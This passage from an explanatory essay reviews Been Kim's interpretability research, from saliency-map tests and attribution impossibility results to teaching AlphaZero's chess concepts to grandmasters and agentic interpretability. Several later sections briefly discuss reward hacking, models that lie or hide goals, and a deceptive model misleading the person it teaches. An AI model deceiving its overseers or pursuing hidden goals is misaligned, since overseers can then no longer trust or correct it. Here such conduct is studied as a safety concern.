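where H is the entropy of the histogram of the map's values. By this score, Guided Backpropagation ranks *above* the gradient and SmoothGrad. No method was consistently best, and a purely random map did not always come last.

The entropy score can miss a change in which part of the image a map highlights, because a histogram doesn't record where the values are. A map that moved from the espresso to the baboon could keep the same entropy and score zero. Hedström and colleagues also measured the reliability of the tests on a scale from 0 to 1. Across 16 settings, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69 and the entropy version between 0.55 and 0.74, a modest improvement. The maps from every method they tried changed to some degree under randomization.

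The rankings from 2018 therefore look unreliable, but the basic comparison is still useful. It takes little compute, and anyone who plans to rely on saliency maps can run it on their own model and data. Researchers have also applied it to other kinds of explanation, as in the 2025 paper by Méloux and colleagues.

### Finding faults planted in a model

A saliency map that depends on the model may still not help its user. To test this, Adebayo, Kim and co-authors trained models with known faults and checked whether explanations revealed those faults.

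*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) tested 15 attribution methods on a network trained to tell birds from dogs, with every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network learned the backgrounds, and classified them with 97% accuracy in pictures with no animal. Most of the methods highlighted the background. Compared with an ideal map that marks only the background, 13 of them had a structural similarity (SSIM) between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two were below 0.08.

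The methods did worse on mislabelled training data. The team flipped 10% of the labels and compared the maps for a mislabelled picture with maps of the same picture from a network trained on the correct label. The structural similarity (SSIM) between them was 0.73 to 0.99, so the maps gave little sign of the error.

They then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog breed classifier. Participants saw images, predictions and maps, and rated, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), whether they would recommend selling the model. The table shows the median ratings for three of the models.

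| Map | Normal model | Model that relies on backgrounds | Model trained on wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Participants rejected the model with wrong labels mainly because its predictions were wrong. With the background model, most noticed that the map highlighted something unexpected, but their ratings varied widely and some still recommended it. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that the maps might matter more in a task where users can't judge the predictions for themselves.

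The fault in that experiment was easy to see. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied the harder case in which the user doesn't know what to look for. They took hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs and added a signal (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to one class only. They counted a model as relying on the signal if adding it to images from other classes changed the prediction to the marked class more than 85% of the time. They counted a model as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time.

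For the tag on hand X-rays, the average SSIM values were:

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model's map of a tagged image, against an ideal map of the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal model's map of a tagged image, against the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Faulty and normal models' maps of an untagged image | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

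The first row is encouraging, but the second shows that the maps also highlight the tag when the model ignores it. A user who saw a bright tag could easily conclude that a sound model relies on it. The third row simulates a user who doesn't know about the tag and looks only at clean images. By the researchers' rule of thumb, values below 0.4 indicate weak similarity, so for three of the methods the maps of the two models differ, but in practice the user has no second model to compare with. None of the methods worked well on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

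TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested those concepts, but it missed the blur. When they tested only ordinary medical concepts, the faulty model looked like the normal one. TCAV gave fewer false alarms than the maps. It had given an unused concept the highest possible score with the coloured bars described earlier, but there the colour was correlated with the class in the training data.

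Finally, 200 people rated dog breed classifiers on the same five-point scale. About half had trained a machine learning model before. Some were warned about possible spurious signals and the rest were not. A control group saw only predictions, and another group saw the training images with the most influence on each prediction. The medians were:

| What participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
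|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Explanations made people somewhat more cautious about the faulty model, but only those given both a warning and TCAV scores tended to reject it. This result is better evidence for TCAV than the 52% result for saliency maps in the original paper. It also shows how much TCAV depends on someone already suspecting the right concept.

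### An impossibility theorem

These experiments don't rule out that a better attribution method would have done well. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large family of methods can't be relied on to show how a model behaves near a given input. Kim is again the last author.

The theorem covers methods that are complete (their attributions add up to the change in output from the baseline) and linear. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of functions, one for each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, a popular method that divides the output among features using a rule from game theory.

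Suppose a user wants to know whether raising a feature slightly would raise the output. With one feature, a baseline of 0 and x = 1, compare two models:

- The first is f(x) = x, which rises steadily from 0 to 1.
- The second rises from 0 to 1.5 at x = 0.75, then falls and passes through 1 at x = 1.

Both models' outputs increase by 1 between the baseline and x, so by completeness both attributions are 1. But the slope at x is 1 for the first model and −2 for the second, so a user can't tell from the attribution whether a small increase in x would raise or lower the output.

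Bilodeau and colleagues show that this is always possible. Whatever a model does near x, one can change its behaviour between there and the baseline to produce any attribution one likes. Now take any rule that uses the attribution to decide between two hypotheses, such as "the output rises" and "the output falls". Two models with opposite behaviour can have the same attribution, so the rule must choose "falls" with the same probability, r, for both. It is right about the rising model with probability 1 − r and about the falling model with probability r. In the worst case, therefore,

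specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

where specificity is the lowest probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the lowest probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the method guarantees nothing better than guessing.

The theorem covers only the worst case over a class of models rich enough to include these constructed examples. Neural networks of reasonable size are rich enough, but the attributions might be more reliable for the networks people actually train. For linear models, the attributions give the right answer. The theorem also doesn't cover plain gradients, which answer the question correctly if the change in the feature is small enough.

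To see whether the problem arises in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They used each method to judge whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the input, sometimes did much better on tables. On images, every method was close to guessing. But the image features were single pixels, which rarely matter much on their own, so the image results may not apply to larger regions such as a watermark.

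The remedy they propose is to query the model directly: change the feature, run the model again and see what happens. If the output can't change faster than a known rate L, they show that n random queries detect an effect of at least ε, within a distance δ of the input, with probability at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and never raise a false alarm. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries give about 92% for one feature. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together, and for ten features it is roughly 20,000 queries. An analyst who suspects a watermark can avoid much of this cost by removing the whole watermark and running the model again. But like TCAV, this only works for someone who already has a suspicion to test.

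## Kim's argument that human-centred interpretability leads to safer AI

Kim has argued since at least 2019 that people need interpretability to use AI safely. Her reasons have changed, partly because saliency maps did badly in tests she helped run.

### Understanding a tool well enough to use it

In a January 2019 interview for Quanta Magazine's *A New Approach to Understanding How Machines Think*, Kim divided interpretability research into two branches. One studies a neural network in full detail, as a scientific object. The other, which she mostly worked on, tries to understand a model just well enough to use it safely. She compared this to cutting down a tree with a chainsaw. She said she doesn't fully understand how a chainsaw works, but she can learn from the manual how to avoid cutting her fingers, and she would rather use it than spend five hours with a handsaw.

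When the interviewer asked whether TCAV was mainly a way of creating trust, Kim said no, because people are gullible and easily made to trust something. She wanted interpretability to reveal when a system is unsafe. For example, doctors might notice that a cancer model often gives a positive result for images with a bluish tint. If "blue" then gets a high TCAV score, they have found a fault.

She also said that people can understand a model by confirming that it reflects useful human knowledge, such as the signs a doctor looks for in a cell sample. In much of her later argument, she seems to be reacting against this idea.

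Kim defended post-hoc methods on the practical grounds, also given in the TCAV paper, that opaque models were already in use for important purposes, many of them at Google.

Cynthia Rudin, with whom Kim had built the Bayesian Case Model, argued the opposite in a 2019 paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. If an explanation matched the model everywhere, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. A separate explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and the user can't tell where. Rudin also denied that readable models are usually less accurate, at least when the data are tables of meaningful features. A few rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use.

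A readable model can also expose a fault that nobody suspected. *Is interpretability for control or for science* (2025), a blog post about a machine learning workshop, gives an example from Rich Caruana's work on healthcare. His additive model, which sums a separate curve for each feature, predicted that patients with asthma had a low risk of dying from pneumonia. The data contained this correlation, probably because hospitals treated these patients more intensively, and a doctor can spot it by reading the model. TCAV, by contrast, missed planted signals unless someone thought to test for them.

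Kim's practical point doesn't answer Rudin's objection that explanations can be unfaithful, and Kim's own later results mostly support that objection. For tables of medical or criminal records, Rudin seems to have the better argument. Her argument is much harder to apply to images and language, where readable models lag behind.

### Studying models as scientific objects

By 2022 Kim was emphasising the scientific branch more. In *Beyond interpretability* (2022), a keynote at the machine learning conference ICLR, she argued that researchers should study AI systems as scientific objects, alone and with people. The ultimate goal was a shared language through which people could learn from AI. According to AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022), she expected this language to be unlike any human language and to vary by task.

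Kim did not think explanations had to be perfect. She described an experiment in which people played chefs in a busy kitchen in a computer game. Some advice included the purpose of an action ("chop tomatoes for the pasta sauce") and some gave only the action. When the researchers added errors to the advice, it still helped players who heard the purpose, but the errors did more harm to players who heard only the action. During training, advice that included the purpose worked as well with errors as without them.

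In an essay that looked ahead to 2023, Kim compared interpretability to drug development, which combines trial and error with biology. She argued that interpretability had plenty of trial and error but no equivalent of biology. Her example of the missing knowledge was a finding from the University of Tübingen that neural networks respond to texture more than to shape. If a saliency map highlights the outline of an elephant, someone who knows this will suspect that the network is responding to the texture of the skin.

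Her claims about safety also became bolder. In her Stanford lecture *Model Interpretability & Editing*, Kim (2023) argued that solving conversation between people and machines is "a superset of solving AI safety". She had in mind reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its training objective without doing what its designers wanted. She said people need a meaningful conversation with such a system to find out what goal it is actually pursuing.

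Kim presented a result in the same lecture that is a reason for caution about this argument. Other researchers had developed ROME, a method for editing a fact in a language model, such as the city where the Space Needle stands. They add noise to the words "Space Needle", restore the original activations in one place at a time, and edit the model where restoring them brings back the right answer, since that is where the fact seems to be stored. Kim's team found that editing layer 6 of the model GPT-J worked well even though many facts seemed to be stored in other layers. How strongly a layer appeared to store a fact had no correlation with how well editing that layer worked. Kim said she still didn't quite understand why. The result suggests that finding something inside a model doesn't necessarily help anyone change it, which matters because making a model safer often requires changing it.

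### What humans know and what machines know

Kim gave her fullest version of the argument in a December 2023 talk, *Alignment and Interpretability*. She defined alignment as making AI reliably do what people think it should do, in line with human values. This raises the technical question of how to encode those values and the normative question of which values to encode.

She then asked the audience to imagine aligning two people from different cultures. Korean has a word, *jeong*, for an attachment that grows slowly, somewhere between liking and love but never romantic. To explain it properly, Kim would have to teach the other person a lot about Korean culture. Machines are further from people than any two cultures are from each other, since they don't have families or share our wish to survive.

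Kim uses H for what humans know and M for what machines know. The two overlap, but each contains things the other lacks. She writes M − H for what machines know and humans don't. Her standard example is move 37 in the second game of the 2016 Go match between DeepMind's AlphaGo and Lee Sedol. Commentators found the move baffling, and it helped AlphaGo win the game. Go players can now explain it in pages of detail, but Kim says they still can't generalize it.

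If M and H were the same, alignment would be easier, though not easy. But people may care about a value for which the machine has no concept, or which it represents in a form they don't recognize. Kim expects unforeseen behaviour to come mainly from M − H. She concludes that people have to learn some of the machine's concepts. They could then build machines that communicate better, so M would also grow towards H. She adds that this "might be the only way" to do interpretability well.

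Kim says that earlier methods, including many of her own, failed because researchers pretended that M equals H. They could see pixels, so they assumed that numbers attached to pixels would explain the model.

This diagnosis doesn't fit the evidence very well, because neither the failure of Guided Backpropagation on ImageNet nor the impossibility theorem depends on a concept that people lack. Kim's second diagnosis in the same talk, that researchers had no clear, measurable goal, seems closer to the truth. Her remedy for that problem was to settle on a goal and query the model directly, which requires no new concepts.

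The main dangers also may not lie in M − H. People understand what lying is, and the hard part with a model that lies is catching it.

An audience member asked why we should expect to capture everything that matters, since even if people learn new concepts and H grows, what remains in M could still include concepts vital for safety. The same person asked why we shouldn't restrict M instead of expanding H. Kim agreed that M and H will never be equal, since even two Koreans in a room disagree, and that some machine concepts may be impossible for people to understand. She said the research community would have to choose which concepts to study, and suggested hallucination as a next step. She took the second question to be about why people shouldn't try to learn all of M, and replied that there isn't time. She therefore didn't address restricting M, which may be the safer option when the concepts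 people lack are dangerous.

Another questioner worried that people would simplify new concepts into something familiar but wrong, as they do with p-values in statistics. Kim had no solution and said that researchers should study people as much as machines.

### Teaching AlphaZero's chess to grandmasters

The main experiment behind this argument uses AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. McGrath and colleagues had already found many human chess concepts in its network (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022), which suggests that machine knowledge (M) and human knowledge (H) do overlap. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, with Kim as last author, then looked for concepts outside that overlap (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

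They started by comparing AlphaZero's games with those of grandmasters. In one late layer of the network, the activations for AlphaZero's positions spanned 8,269 dimensions and those for human positions spanned 7,857. The researchers take this as evidence that M − H is not empty. The evidence is weak, because AlphaZero's positions could produce more varied activations in that layer even if AlphaZero knew nothing that people don't.

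To find individual concepts, they used the search AlphaZero runs before each move, which explores possible continuations. They took positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves, and compared the line of play the search chose with worse lines it had considered. They then looked for a vector v such that

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

where z⁺ₜ is the list of activations after t moves of the chosen line and z⁻ₜ is the same for a worse line. For example, suppose that the first activation is 3 and then 4 along the chosen line, and 1 and then 2 along the worse one. Then v = (1, 0, 0, …) meets the condition. A vector of zeros also meets it trivially, so v has to be non-zero. Among the candidates, the researchers wanted the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to leave few non-zero entries. If the point of a plan is to avoid something, the inequality is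 reversed. Unlike TCAV, this method doesn't need a person to supply examples of the concept.

Most of the vectors were useless or already familiar, so the team applied two filters:

1. **Teachability.** The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the teacher on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating a concept. The researchers trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts. For the concepts they show, students that trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less.
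2. **Novelty.** The researchers tried to rebuild each vector from the main directions in AlphaZero's games and from those in human games. They kept it only if AlphaZero's directions always gave the smaller error. This removed 27.1% of the rest, which leaves fewer than 2 in 100 of the original vectors.

Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then took the test. Each solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, and solved a new set. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

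| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0/12 | 5/12 |
| 2 | 4/12 | 7/12 |
| 3 | 3/12 | 5/12 |
| 4 | 6/16 | 7/15 |

In total, they went from 13 of 52 (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. In her talk, Kim mentioned a 50% improvement on one concept. In the paper, this is one grandmaster going from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4.

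The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small. The usual calculation across concepts gives at least 0.32, based on eight gains, two losses and a net improvement of 11 puzzles. The result could still be statistically significant, but by a much narrower margin.

A bigger problem is that the paper describes no control group of grandmasters, although the AI students had a comparison with random positions. Perhaps any set of surprising AlphaZero moves would have prompted the grandmasters to look for stranger ideas in the last round. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think players at this level are less susceptible to it. They call the study a proof of concept.

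In one of the puzzles, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn, and only then retreated to e3. The pawn move weakens Black's king, so White can later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice loses. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas, but Schut and colleagues consider the combination new. This may be new knowledge, but it is much closer to H than the picture of two separate circles suggests.

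### From chess to human values

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, linked it to a world where human agency doesn't "come second". Kim chose chess because it avoids the problems that make this goal hard. The winner is clear, ratings identify the best players, and AlphaZero is so much stronger than people that its moves can be treated as the correct answers. By contrast, she pointed out, even good doctors disagree about who is right.

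There is no list of correct answers against which to check a model's values. If a model's concept of fairness differs from ours, its concept may capture something we missed, or it may be wrong. In either case, a person who learned to predict the model's judgments would score well on a test like the grandmasters'. The test would still be useful, since anyone overseeing a model benefits from being able to predict it, but a high score wouldn't show that the model's values were good.

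The teaching also went in only one direction. The grandmasters learned from AlphaZero, whereas alignment mostly requires the machine to adapt to people. Kim seems to accept the distinction. According to the blog post about the July 2025 workshop where she spoke, she used "interpretability" for bringing M to H and "controllability" for the reverse, and the post puts alignment under controllability. The lesson that does carry over from chess is that people may be able to learn a concept from examples before anyone can put it into words.

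### New words for machine concepts

The grandmasters had no names for the concepts they learned. In the position paper *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose inventing words for such concepts. In their view, a good new word is general enough to reuse but specific enough to be precise.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the idea on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small language model. A language model represents each word, or part of a word, as a list of numbers called an embedding. The team added one new word and trained only that word's embedding. Each training example paired a question that ended with a request for a "[new word] answer" with a response that showed the concept, such as a one-sentence answer.

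Across seven concepts, the new words closed 92% of the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the training examples. The word for long answers was the weakest, at 36%. The researchers then asked the model what each word meant and replaced the word in the prompt with the model's description, which closed 83% of the gap on average. Single synonyms were less effective, at 25% for the first one the model offered.

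One synonym for the single-sentence word was "lack", which makes no sense to a person. But asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also cut the median response from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. This is a small example of a word having a meaning for two models that it doesn't have for people. It is also a warning, because a person reading the list of synonyms would probably have dismissed "lack" as noise.

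People had chosen all seven concepts, such as flattery and brevity, and already understood them. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people can teach a model their concepts than that they can learn the model's. The paper's closest example of a machine concept is a word for responses to which a stronger Gemini model assigns a higher probability.

### Asking the model to teach

In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025), Kim, Hewitt and three colleagues go further and propose that the model explain itself. They call a method agentic if the model takes the initiative in a conversation and tracks what the user knows to help the user predict and understand it. For example, a language-model version of AlphaZero could work out that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with positional play, and set puzzles to match. The paper's examples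 are hypothetical, and it reports no experiments.

Kim and colleagues accept that models often can't correctly explain their own behaviour. They hope that a person's questions can help both the person and the model find the reasons for it, and they propose checking the result by asking the person to predict the model's behaviour on new cases. Comparing methods will be hard, because each conversation depends on the person taking part.

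They also concede that a deceptive model could mislead the person it is teaching. For high-stakes uses, such as checking a model for hidden goals, they say that inspecting its internals directly may be more suitable. As a partial answer, they propose "open-model surgery", in which researchers question a model while altering its activations and look for contradictions between its answers and its internals. Nobody knows yet whether this would expose a capable deceptive model.

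This concession considerably narrows the safety argument Kim made in 2023, when she presented communication as a superset of AI safety. In *Agentic interpretability* (2025), a post about the paper, the same five researchers say that one of the main benefits for safety is helping people keep understanding AI systems instead of handing all decisions to them. They hope this will reduce gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as AI takes over more of what they do. One commenter objected that this problem comes from incentives, and that people can understand what is happening and still be unable to stop it. A reply conceded that agentic interpretability isn't a full answer but maintained that it helps by making it easier to keep a person informed.

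A co-author of the paper also warned in the comments that a model that understands its users better may become better at deceiving them. The co-author would hesitate to make such training standard practice before there are better defences against deception.

### The forecast that people might drop AI

In the 2019 interview, Kim said that if researchers didn't solve the problem of interpretability, people might abandon AI: "We might just drop it". She thought this was unlikely at the time, given the money and excitement around AI, but possible in the long run. As a precedent, she cited expert systems, programs from the 1980s that people later abandoned. The comparison is weak because expert systems ran on rules that a person could read, so opacity is very unlikely to be the reason people abandoned them.

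By late 2026, people had not abandoned AI, and researchers had not solved interpretability. The overview of IPAM's *Foundations of Interpretability* (2026), a workshop Kim helped organize, describes the reasons neural networks work as still unclear and models as driving profound changes in society. Kim gave no date for her forecast, so it could still come true, but so far people have been willing to adopt systems that nobody fully understands.

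Kim's recent work is more concerned with the opposite danger, that people will keep using AI while understanding less and less of it. The titles of her 2026 talks suggest that she still has this concern. In April she gave *Better Together: The Case for Human-AGI Synergy*, and in August, at the IPAM workshop, *Changing Shapes: Interpretability, AI, and the Future of Human Agency*. This danger seems a sounder basis for her argument than the 2019 forecast, since the past seven years give little reason to expect that users will reject a model just because they can't understand it.
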